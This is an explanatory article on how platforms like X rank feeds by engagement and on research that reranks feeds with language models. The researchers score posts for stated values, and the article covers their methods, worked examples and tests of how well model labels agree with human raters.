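# Reranking Social Media Feeds by Stated Values with Language Models: Methods, Measured Effects and Risks

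## Engagement ranking and the proposal to rank by stated values

Value-based reranking orders a social media feed by the values its posts express. Someone writes down a value, such as care for others or respect for political opponents. A large language model then scores each post for how strongly it expresses that value, and the score moves the post up or down the feed. Researchers have worked on the method since 2023. The large platforms mostly order posts by engagement instead, meaning the clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time that each post will probably get from the user.

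The order of posts matters because most users stop scrolling before they reach those ranked lowest. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites Instagram's report that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

### How a platform builds a feed

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a sequence of steps that many large platforms share. Some of its authors worked on such systems at companies like Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderation first removes posts that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation, which is fast and rough, then narrows what may be billions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand that could suit the user. A slower model scores each candidate, and the platform sorts by score. Many systems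 then make one more pass, comparing the posts with each other so that a single author or topic does not fill the screen.

X (2026), formerly Twitter, documents these steps in the published code for its "For You" feed. Candidate posts come from accounts the user follows and from a similarity search over everyone else's posts. For each candidate, a neural network uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict the probability of fifteen reactions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a pause to read, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights, so posts that will probably annoy the user rank lower. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann considers the release less transparent than it looks, because a trained model now controls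 the selection, which readable rules used to shape.

A platform may want advertising revenue, contented users who come back, and perhaps a healthier public debate, but nobody can measure how much showing one post to one person contributes to any of these. The platform can immediately record whether the person reacted to the post, and Narayanan considers this the great advantage of engagement as a target. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) want to replace much of engagement ranking, but they grant in *Bridging Systems* that engagement is often an effective guide to what people want.

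### Why the order is not neutral

A formula of this kind favours some posts over others, even though it has no term for politics, kindness or truth. When Twitter released its ranking code in 2023, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The example below applies these weights to two posts a user could see, using invented probabilities. One post shows a town library reopening after a flood, and the other mocks people who vote for a rival party.

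| Reaction | Weight | Library post | Mocking post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 20% | 5% |
| Retweet | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Reply | 27 | 1% | 4% |
| Score | | 0.39 | 1.13 |

The user is four times as likely to like the library post, but the mocking post scores nearly three times as high because people argue with it, and an angry reply adds as much to the score as a friendly one. If Twitter had given replies the same weight as retweets, the library post would have ranked first, scoring 0.13 against 0.085. Whoever sets the weights is therefore choosing which kinds of content rank higher, whether or not they mean to.

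X has since changed the weights. Peter Mick, a commentator who reads each release of X's code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that, as of December 2026, a like counts for 0.708 points and a reply between people who follow each other counts for 20. The mocking post still ranks higher under these weights. Mick also found that X now labels posts that fish for replies and has written code to stop counting predicted replies for them, though Mick could not confirm that X had turned that code on.

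Platforms have patched their formulas in this way for years. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, but sexualized thumbnails spread across the site, so it switched to expected watch time. In 2018 Facebook adopted a score called "meaningful social interactions" to favour friends and family over brands and media. According to Narayanan, the change had the opposite effect, and outrage and division gained reach. Bernstein, Christin and colleagues, in *Embedding Societal Values into Social Media Algorithms* (2023), list other fixes, such as Facebook's use of surveys to demote posts that people dislike but would click on anyway. They object that each fix addresses one failure, while the core of the system still serves the individual user's agency, enjoyment and stimulation. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2026), similarly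 argue that a supposedly value-free target ends up emphasizing short-term individual values such as enjoyment and novelty.

It follows from arithmetic that a weighted sum favours some posts, but not that those posts make people more hostile to each other. Ovadya and Thorburn describe the causal link between digital communication and political division as contested. The case for changing the order of posts therefore needs evidence that a different order affects the people who read them.

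### Where the proposal came from

Stray and colleagues define values as what a person or group considers important in life, a definition they took from an older tradition in design research. Their argument for building values into ranking starts from the point that a ranking algorithm needs something to maximize. A rule against recommending false news, for example, does not determine which of the remaining stories a system should recommend. Critics of engagement therefore need to say what should replace it.

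They also described how a company might build a value into its ranking, using the example of a news service that wants its readers to encounter constructive disagreement. Its staff would write a description of what they mean by that, pay people to label sets of articles against the description, train a model on the labels and use the model's predictions in the ranking. Labelling is the expensive part, because paid raters are slow and often disagree, and the labels for one value are of little use for the next.

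Ovadya and Thorburn focused on one aim, bridging, which means increasing mutual understanding and trust across divides so that people can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. They want to improve conflict without making everyone hold the same opinions. One way to detect bridging content is to look at who approves of it. Community Notes, the feature that lets users of X attach corrections to misleading posts, publishes a note only when raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. This method doesn't analyze the text, so it can work in any language, but it only works after people have reacted. Another way, used in value-based reranking, is to analyze the post itself and estimate whether it is, for example, contemptuous or dehumanizing.

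Ovadya and Thorburn considered it an open question how much engagement a platform would lose by adopting bridging. They also worried that a feed that rewards whatever both sides approve of might fill up with "bridging-bait", such as cat memes.

In September 2023, Bernstein and colleagues proposed a general method for using social science measures in feed ranking. Social scientists have spent decades turning abstract concepts into questionnaires and coding manuals precise enough for two trained people to give the same text similar ratings. Under the proposal, a language model would apply these instruments, and its ratings would influence the feed after being checked against those of human annotators. The worked example came from Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023). Their paper, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, started from a survey measure of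 antidemocratic attitudes. One part of that measure is support for partisan violence, defined as "willingness to use violent tactics against outpartisans" (supporters of the other party). The prompt contained this definition, a few examples and a request to rate a message from 1 to 3.

Earlier methods relied on word lists, which fail easily on ordinary usage, or on classifiers that needed new human labels for every value. A language model can instead classify posts from a written definition of the value. Adding a value can therefore take little work, as Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) show in *Alexandria*, a browser extension that reorders X feeds. They took a definition of "caring for others" from a study of tourism marketing on Weibo, the Chinese social network, and deleted the marketing terms. They then put the rest, "users express their concerns for others such as their health and happiness",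 into a standard labelling prompt.

The sentence in the prompt is a proxy for the value, much as a like is a proxy for satisfaction. Bernstein and colleagues warn that an algorithm can exploit the gap between a proxy and what it represents. For example, a post can sound caring without showing any real concern for others.

### Who chooses the value

In one form of the proposal, a designer chooses the value for society's sake. Jia and colleagues took this approach. The designer, who may be a platform, a research team or conceivably a regulator, chooses on users' behalf because the harm may fall on other people. A user who enjoys posts insulting the opposing political party has no personal reason to ask for fewer of them.

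In the other form, each user chooses the values. Kolluri and colleagues criticize earlier work for relying on single values that researchers or platforms picked without asking users. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let users put weights on 19 basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz placed values that are in tension, such as achievement and caring, opposite each other, so a user who wants more of everything has to face the trade-offs.

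The two forms need the same classifier but have to meet different standards. A feed ranked by a value the user chose succeeds when it gives that user what they asked for. A designer who chooses a value for society has to show that the change benefits people who may never have wanted it, and has to justify imposing it on them. User choice avoids most of that burden, but Stray and colleagues found that most people never use the controls on their recommendations. Those who would turn on a less hostile feed may also be the people who were already least hostile. Bernstein and colleagues allow for both forms, and suggest that a network like Bluesky could offer an opt-in "prodemocratic feed".

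Commercial platforms have given users somewhat more control over their feeds. In June 2026, Threads, Meta's competitor to X, launched a feature called "Your Algo" that lets people set what their feed shows, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *X平台官宣调整推荐算法* (2026). Such control need not involve values, since a user who asks for less football has expressed only an interest.

### Moving, adding and removing posts

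Once a post has a score, a system can move it up or down, remove it from the feed, or add a post that the platform had not selected. Moving posts doesn't change which posts are in the feed, so if none of them are kind, reordering won't make the feed kind. Adding posts avoids this limit but requires an outside source, which raises the question of who chose that source. Removing posts takes a choice away from the reader, although the posts stay on the platform for everyone else.

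Studies mix these operations. In a ten-day experiment on X, researchers moved hostile political posts. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared five altered feeds over six months. Two only reordered existing posts, one inserted news articles, and two replaced political posts with others, which combines removal and addition. Researchers therefore cannot infer the effect of reordering alone from a feed with replaced posts.

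Of the four, downranking may have the mildest effect on one person's screen, but it can severely limit a post's reach across a whole platform, because a post spreads only if the people who see it pass it on. Narayanan simulated a post that would have reached most of a network. Cutting each user's chance of seeing it by 10% hardly changed its reach, while a 20% cut reduced its reach tenfold. Narayanan attaches no importance to the exact figures, which come from a simplified model, but the large difference between the two results explains why a modest penalty can stop a post from spreading without its author noticing.

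### Terms for measuring the effects

Many experiments on value-based reranking aim to change affective polarization, the dislike and distrust that people feel toward supporters of the other party. This differs from ideological polarization, which is the distance between the parties' policy positions. One can occur without the other. For example, neighbours who want the same tax rate may still despise each other's party.

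The usual measure is the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate their feelings toward a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees. Some researchers report changes in this gap and others report changes in warmth toward the other party alone, so a "two-degree" change can refer to either.

In a randomized experiment, chance decides who gets the altered feed and who keeps the ordinary one as the control group. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If they later differ by more than chance would produce, only the feed can explain the difference.

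Preregistration means that researchers file their outcomes and analysis method before they see the data. A team that measures ten unrelated outcomes has about a 40% chance of finding at least one apparent effect at the usual 5% threshold, even if the feed does nothing. Without preregistration, the team could then focus its paper on that effect.

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people differ on an outcome. If feeling-thermometer ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 degrees, a feed that raises them by 2 degrees has an effect of 0.1 SD. Using SDs lets readers roughly compare effects on different scales, such as a thermometer and a well-being questionnaire. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD a small effect.

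A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated so that the ranges from about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study would contain the true effect. If a feed warms people's feelings by an estimated 2 degrees and the interval runs from 0.5 to 3.5, researchers call the effect statistically significant because the interval excludes zero. An interval from −1 to 5 around the same estimate is equally compatible with no effect and with an effect of 4 degrees, so it is weak evidence that the feed makes no difference.

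## How a stated value becomes the order of a feed

To sort a feed by a stated value, designers have to decide how the model labels each post and how a formula combines the labels. These choices can change a feed as much as the value itself. They differ across three systems, although Tiziano Piccardi and Michael Bernstein worked on all three.

### From a definition to a label

For their ten-day experiment on X, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues needed to recognize posts that might make people more hostile to the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), they took eight attitudes from an earlier study that had tested 25 ways of reducing them. They call the eight "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" (AAPA).

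| Attitude | What it means |
|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Dislike of the other party's supporters |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Willingness to give up democratic principles for partisan gain |
| Support for partisan violence | Willingness to use violent tactics against the other side |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Willingness to ignore democratic practices to get one's own candidates elected |
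| Opposition to bipartisanship | Resistance to working with the other party |
| Social distrust | Distrust of people in general |
| Social distance | Resistance to personal contact with the other side |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | Skepticism toward facts that favor the other party's worldview |

A small, fast model first picks out the political posts, including posts about social issues and current events. GPT-3.5 then receives a separate prompt for each attitude, containing a question, the attitude's definition and up to ten posts, and answers yes or no for each post. A post's score is the number of yeses, from zero to eight, and a post with four or more counts as AAPA. Before the researchers changed the feeds, about a third of the political posts that participants saw met this threshold.

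A post can meet the threshold without being antidemocratic in the ordinary sense. In participants' feeds, partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts tended to occur together. Expressing only these four is enough to meet the threshold, whereas supporting political violence and expressing just two of the other attitudes is not. The prompt for biased evaluation covers messages that "discuss a controversial issue with a certain political stance", which describes much ordinary political opinion.

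Alexandria, the browser extension that reorders X feeds, offers a library of values instead of a single composite. Kolluri and colleagues started with 145 values from six published lists, though a table in their appendix adds up to 146. Three lists came from general research on values and needs: Rokeach's value survey, Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The other three covered recommender systems, Reddit communities and Weibo.

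Two team members independently checked each value against three criteria and then settled their disagreements. The value had to concern a post's content, which ruled out "control over your recommender". It had to be visible in a single post, which ruled out "diversity of content". It also could not depend heavily on individual taste, which ruled out "personal preferences". This left 111 values. The Reddit list shrank the most, from 29 to 9, partly because some of its values, such as community size, describe whole communities.

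To find overlapping values, the team then collected posts from the feeds of 100 X users, labelled them for all 111 values and calculated the correlation between each pair. If a pair had a correlation of at least 0.6, where 1 would mean that the two always rise and fall together, they kept the value that came first and dropped the other. For example, they kept "cheerful" and dropped "happiness". This left a library of 78 values, and fewer than 3% of the posts expressed none of them. Merging values gives users a shorter list, but values that occur in the same posts don't necessarily mean the same thing, and Kolluri and colleagues accept that they may have merged some that people would want to keep apart.

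The researchers kept the original wording of the definitions where they could, which sometimes produces odd instructions. The definition of "Spam, Reposts, Bots" is "Commenting on the presence of unwanted or automated content." Read literally, this fits a post complaining about bots better than a post written by one, so a user who downranks the value could push down the complaints but not the spam. The appendix also gives "accuracy (factuality)" as an example of a value they dropped because judging it requires outside fact-checking, yet it appears among the final 78. A model that receives only the post often can't determine whether it is accurate, though it may be able to judge whether it sounds accurate.

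For each post, GPT-4o-mini receives the text, any images and the definitions of the values the user selected. It rates each value 0 if the post does not reflect it or the case is unclear, 1 if the post reflects it weakly and 2 if the post reflects it strongly.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues instead used Schwartz's 19 values, which are arranged in a circle. The circle has four sections, with self-transcendence opposite self-enhancement and openness to change opposite conservation. Neighbouring values share a motivation, while opposite ones conflict. The table uses the simpler names shown to users.

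| Section of the circle | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thoughts, independent actions, novelty, pleasure |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power, wealth, reputation |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, lawfulness, respect, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, responsibility, equality, connection to nature, tolerance |

GPT-4o rates a post on all 19 values in one prompt, which includes two example posts that the researchers coded by hand. A rating of 1 means that the post slightly reflects the value, and a 6 means that it strongly reflects it. A post gets a 0 if it is unrelated to the value or contradicts it. A post mocking sick people therefore gets the same caring score as a football result, so asking for more caring does not lower the mocking post relative to the football result.

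| | AAPA | Alexandria | Schwartz method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts scored | Political posts only | All collected posts | All collected posts |
| Labels | 8 attitudes | The user's selection from 78 values | 19 values |
| Scale | Yes or no | 0 to 2 | 0 to 6 |
| Use of the labels | Count, with a threshold of four | Weighted sum | Weighted sum |
| Who sets the priorities | Researchers | User | User |

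In annotation tests of Alexandria and the Schwartz method, the model's labels were on average closer to the typical human rating than an individual rater's were.

### From labels to an order

In the AAPA experiment, Piccardi and colleagues pushed down only the flagged posts and left the rest of the feed in X's order. Each flagged post fell by its position multiplied by its score and then by ten, so a post in third place with a score of 4 would drop 120 places. Reaching it meant scrolling that far in one continuous session, and the median participant saw only 94 posts in a whole day, so most people would not have reached it on an ordinary day. Downranking this strong comes close to removal, although the post remains in the feed.

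Alexandria and the Schwartz method re-sort the whole set of collected posts using a weighted sum like X's own, with value ratings in place of predicted reactions. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, where a negative weight means "show me less of this". The score of a post is

s = r · w = r₁w₁ + r₂w₂ + … + rₙwₙ

where r is the list of the post's value ratings and w is the list of the user's weights. The post with the highest total goes first.

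Suppose X has selected four posts for two users, Ana and Ben, who both use the 0-to-6 scale with three values. Ana gives caring a weight of 1, achievement −0.5 and tradition 0.25. Ben gives caring 0.25, achievement 1 and tradition −0.5. The posts and ratings are invented, and the table lists the posts in X's original order.

| Post | Caring | Achievement | Tradition | Ana's score | Ben's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
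| A founder celebrates record sales | 0 | 6 | 0 | −3 | 6 |
| Neighbours cook for a sick family | 6 | 0 | 1 | 6.25 | 1 |
| A grandmother shares a holiday recipe | 2 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| A graduate thanks the aunt who supported her | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 |

The graduate's post scores 4 × 1 + 5 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.25 = 1.5 for Ana and 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 1 + 0 × (−0.5) = 6 for Ben. In Ben's feed, it ties for first with the founder's post. The Schwartz method keeps tied posts in the platform's order, so the founder's post stays ahead of the graduate's.

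| Place | Ana's feed | Ben's feed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neighbours | Founder |
| 2 | Recipe | Graduate |
| 3 | Graduate | Neighbours |
| 4 | Founder | Recipe |

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order. If Ana halved all her weights, every score would halve and her feed would stay the same. A user who selects a single value will therefore see no difference between a slider set to 0.1 and one set to 1. The setting would matter if the sum also included the platform's engagement score, an option Jahanbakhsh and colleagues mention. They left that score out because the posts had already passed through X's engagement ranking.

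A weighted sum cannot express every preference. Ana might want tolerance in political posts and not care about it elsewhere, but a weight on tolerance also raises a post about putting up with a neighbour's drum practice. The AAPA system avoids this problem for politics by filtering posts before scoring them. A designer could also add a separate label for "tolerance in a political post", but would then need another label for every combination someone might want.

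Users also cannot veto posts that express a value they weight negatively. If Ben gives two values a weight of 1 and a third −1, a post that scores 6 on all three gets 6 points and ranks ahead of any neutral post. Several weakly expressed values can likewise outweigh one strongly expressed value. And because the formula scores each post separately, it can't ensure a mix of posts. If X sends Ben ten sales announcements, all ten may go to the top. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that linear weights miss preferences that depend on combinations of values, but chose them as a starting point because they are interpretable and common in industry.

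### Asking a model for the whole order

An alternative is to describe the desired feed in ordinary language and let the model produce the order. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with YouTube recommendations in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had replayed the viewing histories of US adults through automated accounts and recorded the 30 videos YouTube suggested at each step. The language model received short summaries of the last ten videos watched and of the 30 suggestions, then reordered the suggestions. It did not score individual values, and nobody set weights.

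The researchers compared two prompts. In the plain prompt, they asked for the best match with the person's recent viewing. In the constrained prompt, they also asked for a wider range of topics and political viewpoints, and for conspiratorial or extreme political content to be ranked lower. The table shows the probability that a conspiratorial or extreme video ranked above one without such content, for people with right-leaning viewing histories. A random order would give 0.50, and YouTube's own order gave 0.48.

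| Model | Plain prompt | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.62 | 0.29 |

A few sentences in the prompt therefore made a large difference. The constrained prompt lost most of the relevance the plain prompt had gained, but its lists still matched people's viewing at least as well as YouTube's order did. The request for a wider range of viewpoints achieved less, since political diversity near the top was about the same as in YouTube's order. These results depend on GPT-4o-mini's judgment of which videos were conspiratorial or extreme, and human annotators agreed with only 62% of its flags. No viewers saw the new lists, so the study doesn't show how people would react.

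A model that ranks a whole list can follow requests that a weighted sum cannot express, such as a mixture of viewpoints or a rule that applies only to politics, but nobody can see how it weighs one consideration against another. In a further test with artificial viewing histories, Ghasemian and colleagues had the models choose between videos on the same topic from the opposing side and videos on other topics from the viewer's own side. Under the plain prompt, the models mostly chose the same topic when it was abortion or immigration, but leaned toward the viewer's side when it was elections, although the prompt did not mention partisanship. When the researchers asked for partisan content, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 590 of 600 requests. A platform that ranks this way would depend partly on the policies of the company that trained the model.

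Scoring posts one at a time also makes the results easier to reuse. Once a model has rated a post for caring, the same rating works for every user, and changing a user's weights takes only arithmetic. A model that orders whole lists has to run again for each person and each new set of posts.

### Changing the feed from outside the platform

Researchers usually can't alter the ranking on X's servers, so they change the feed after X sends it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, explain how to do this with a browser extension, a small program that a participant installs. When someone opens X, the page requests a batch of about 35 posts. The extension intercepts X's response before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server, which scores and reorders them. The extension then passes the reordered posts to the page, which displays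 them like any other feed.

Scoring has to be quick. In the AAPA experiment, the server sent many requests to the language model at once and reused stored scores for posts that appeared in several feeds. If the model took more than eight seconds to answer, the server recorded the attitude as absent, so a slow connection could let a hostile post through.

The first batch of posts took about three seconds longer than usual to appear. X loads later batches in the background while people scroll, so they rarely notice further delays. Only 24 of the 1,256 participants mentioned the delay afterwards. The control group's posts went through the same process, but the server discarded the new order, so both groups waited equally long.

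Alexandria takes five to ten seconds to rerank a feed, mostly because it has to scroll through the feed in the background to collect about 70 posts and wait for X to deliver them. It does this again when the user scrolls for more posts or changes a value. Research cited in Piccardi and colleagues' guide suggests that people's attitudes to a website worsen after about four seconds of waiting, and that many give up or switch tasks after about ten. Paid study participants may tolerate Alexandria's delay, but it would be a drawback in a product for daily use.

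The method works only in desktop browsers, because the large platforms' mobile apps generally do not allow such changes. On one of the two recruitment services for the AAPA experiment, only 1,753 of the 4,293 people who began screening installed the extension and opened X, mainly because the others were using phones or other unsupported devices. Participants also have to let outsiders process their feeds, and both Alexandria and the AAPA system send posts to OpenAI for scoring.

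An extension also has only the 35 or 70 posts that the platform has already delivered. These are enough for downranking, because any unwanted posts are already among them, but they may include few suitable posts to move up. To increase exposure to AAPA posts, Piccardi and colleagues had to add posts from the feeds of other participants with the same political leaning.

X has also already chosen the available posts, largely for engagement. A user who asks Alexandria for wisdom gets the wisest of those posts, but a thoughtful post that X ranked 500th never reaches the extension. Experiments with extensions may therefore underestimate how much a platform could change a feed by applying the same values to every post it could show.

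### How position affects attention

The order of a feed determines which posts people scroll far enough to see, and it could also affect which of those posts they choose to read. Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Ranking Effect* by showing 585 people screenshots of r/popular, Reddit's feed of trending posts. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants picked one to three they wanted to read. The researchers rotated the posts so that different people saw the same post in different positions, with mostly the same neighbours.

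A post in sixth to tenth place had roughly 40% lower odds of selection than the same post in first place. The top position received 13.3% of all selections, and each of the bottom five received between 8.2% and 9.6%. Interest in a post's topic raised the odds by about 40%, not quite enough to offset a move from first place to the lower half. Yet only 4.6% of participants named position as a reason for their choices.

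A post's position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people considered it. If this also holds for personal feeds, reranking mainly changes which posts people read, not what they think of each one. The experiment probably understates the effect of large moves, because participants had all ten posts in front of them and had to choose at least one. On X, a post that falls 120 places may never appear on screen.

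## Annotation tests of whether language models label values as people do

Researchers compare a model's ratings with people's because no post has a true score for a value such as caring. They ask several people to rate the same posts and measure how far the model's rating is from the average of those people's ratings. To judge whether that distance is large, they also measure how far each person's rating is from the average of the others' ratings.

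### The calculation for one post

Suppose five people rate a post for caring on Alexandria's scale of 0 to 2.

| Rater | Rating | Average of the other four | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The average distance for the people is 0.8. The average of all five ratings is 1.2, which Kolluri and colleagues round to 1 before comparing it with the model's rating. The model's error is 0 if it answers 1, and 1 if it answers 0 or 2. The mean absolute error is the average of these errors over many posts, and lower is better.

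A model can do well on this test without much insight. In the example, a program that gave every post a 1 without reading it would beat all five people. Beating them means only that the model predicts the average rating better than a randomly chosen person does, and this gets easier as people disagree more.

### Tests of the values users can choose

For Alexandria, Kolluri and colleagues randomly picked two values from each of their six source lists. Five US raters labelled about 30 posts for each of the 12 values. GPT-4o-mini had a mean error of 0.45, compared with 0.61 for a single person, and did better on every value except restraint and diversity.

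The model also agreed with people 81.2% of the time on whether a value was present, ranging from 68.8% for restraint to 100% for biological and physiological needs. Many values are rare on X, so the researchers chose equal numbers of posts that the model had rated 0, 1 and 2. Most of the sample therefore expressed the value in question, and the published figures imply that a program that always answered "present" would have been right about 70% of the time, only about 11 percentage points below the model. With 30 posts per value, a single post changes the accuracy for that value by about three percentage points. The test did not cover the other 66 values in the library.

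Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had more data for the Schwartz values, with 4,562 posts from X (4,503 according to their appendix), each rated by at least four people. On the 0-to-6 scale, GPT-4o had a mean error of 0.95, against 1.07 for a single person. It did worse than people on novelty, achievement and a third value, which was pleasure according to the main text but personal security according to the table of results. On a measure of error that counts large mistakes more heavily, the model scored 1.45 and people 1.74, and people did better only on personal security.

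### How much the raters disagree

Those posts came from a dataset that Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose Values?*. They trained participants on what the values mean, turned away those who failed a short test, and paid the remaining 1,079 Americans to rate 30 posts each. The raters still disagreed widely. For example, one post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it agreed that it strongly expressed equality and did not express tradition, but they were split on whether it expressed humility.

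Epstein and colleagues measured agreement differently. For each post, they ranked the 19 values by how strongly each rater saw them, then compared two raters' rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.201 between two people and 0.165 between a person and GPT-4o, so by this measure the model agreed with people less than they agreed with each other.

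The measure is harsh because most of the 19 ratings are zero, so a one-point change in one rating can alter their order, and because posts in which a rater saw no values are excluded even if everyone agreed. But it is applied to people and the model in the same way, so the model's lower score still counts against it. The two results are compatible, because a model can stay close to the average on each value and still be poor at identifying which values stand out in a post.

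Reranking depends on whether the model puts posts in the same order as people would, and neither measure tests this directly. If a model rated every post one point too high for caring, its error would be large, but a feed sorted by caring alone would not change.

Epstein and colleagues made up part of the model's shortfall by training GPT-4o further on just 600 posts that raters had mostly agreed about. This raised its correlation with individual people to 0.294, about as good as the average of eight or more other raters. They then adjusted the predictions using each person's answers to 25 questions about divisive posts, which raised the correlation to 0.334.

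Some of the disagreement was related to the raters' own values and politics. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, wealth and societal security, how much raters cared about the value predicted whether they saw it in posts. Republicans were more likely than others to see humility, pleasure and connection to nature, among other values. Averaging across all raters hides these differences. The personal adjustment helped Republicans and men more than others, which suggests the consensus labels had fitted them less well.

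When a user controls their own feed, their own judgment of what a post expresses matters most. If the user and the average American disagree about what counts as humility, a model that matches the average will show that user the wrong posts. A designer who ranks posts to benefit society needs to label each post the same way for everyone, and has to decide whose judgment the labels should match.

### The test behind the AAPA classifier

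In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia and colleagues used trained annotators instead of a crowd. Two members of the research team wrote a detailed coding scheme and rated 405 political Facebook posts from 1 to 3 on each of the eight attitudes. The team refined its prompts on 205 of these posts and tested GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the remaining 200.

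The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and 0 when they match no better than chance. The first column compares the two annotators with each other, and the others compare each model with the manual ratings.

| Attitude | Two annotators | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.80 | −0.09 | 0.00 |
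| Support for partisan violence | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 0.80 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Opposition to bipartisanship | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Social distrust | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Social distance | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Biased evaluation of politicized facts | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Total score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Piccardi and colleagues say the classifier agrees with trained annotators as closely as the annotators agree with each other. GPT-4's total scores agree well with the manual totals, but less closely than the annotators agree with each other. The two sets of totals also ranked the posts fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.75.

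GPT-4 did worst on the two attitudes closest to "antidemocratic" in the ordinary sense. Jia and colleagues explain that these were extremely rare, with annotators giving 99% of the posts the lowest rating on both. When ratings vary this little, a few disagreements can lower alpha sharply. But GPT-4's ratings for undemocratic practices also differed from the annotators' on more than a quarter of the posts, mostly because it rated posts as showing some support when the annotators had found none.

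A model can get the total right while mislabeling individual attitudes, partly because the coding scheme counts "emotion or exaggeration" toward all eight attitudes and name-calling toward six. A model that recognizes heated language will therefore get much of the total right.

The test is also only indirect evidence about the classifier Piccardi and colleagues used on X, because they ran GPT-3.5 with short yes-or-no prompts that left out the list of factors, and applied it to posts from a different platform. They directly tested the smaller model that picks out political posts, using 300 posts that three people each labelled. About 92% of the posts it flagged were political by majority vote, and it found about 90% of the political ones.

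### Mistakes that agreement can hide

People and a model can agree and both be wrong if they apply the same flawed definition. Under the scheme Jia and colleagues used, events that damage trust, such as a mass shooting, could count toward a post's score for social distance. A sober news report about a shooting could therefore score higher than one about a road opening, and an annotator who followed the instructions would agree with the model's label.

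The prompts for the X experiment dropped the reference to shootings, but the social distance prompt still mentions terms that increase "insecurity, hate, prejudice, or discrimination". A report about a hate crime could contain many such terms. When a post quoted another, the system added the quoted text to the model's input, so if someone quoted a threat to condemn it, the input would include both the threat and the criticism. The classifier received no images, so it would miss an insult in a picture.

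The Schwartz method has a similar problem with caring. One of the two worked examples in its prompt is a post from a war zone about a child killed while carrying a white flag. The researchers rated it 6 for caring and 5 for equality. These ratings are reasonable, since its writer is clearly distressed by the death, but a user who raises the setting for caring to get a gentler feed may see more posts like it.

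Annotation tests also leave out many of the hardest posts. Kolluri and colleagues removed posts that a model judged hard to understand without more context. Epstein and colleagues did the same, and only 63% of their posts passed. An extension on a real feed has to label those posts too, such as fragments of arguments and jokes that depend on knowing the author, so its accuracy is probably lower than in the tests.

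### Political lean and changes of prompt or model

In the feeds Piccardi and colleagues collected before changing anything, the classifier flagged 34% of political posts shown to Republicans and 29% of those shown to Democrats. Republican feeds may have contained more hostility, or the classifier may have been more likely to flag right-leaning language. Finding out would require comparing its labels with human labels separately for posts from each side, but Jia and colleagues report agreement only for all posts together.

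Models can make errors that favour one side. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three small open models (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on tweets that people had already labelled. In a set of 280 tweets about abortion, people had labelled 67.5% as opposed to it. Zephyr labelled only 27.9% as opposed, and the other two 43.9% each, because all three labelled many of the opposing tweets as neutral. A feed that used such labels to balance opinions on abortion would undercount the opposing tweets.

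Mistral flagged as hate speech 60% of the tweets that people considered harmless. Zephyr missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. Zephyr's errors cancelled out, so its estimate of how much hate speech there was, 43%, matched the human figure. Checking only that total would not have revealed the errors, but ranking a feed by these labels would have moved many of the wrong posts. The models also had trouble with irony, scoring between 0.62 and 0.80 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

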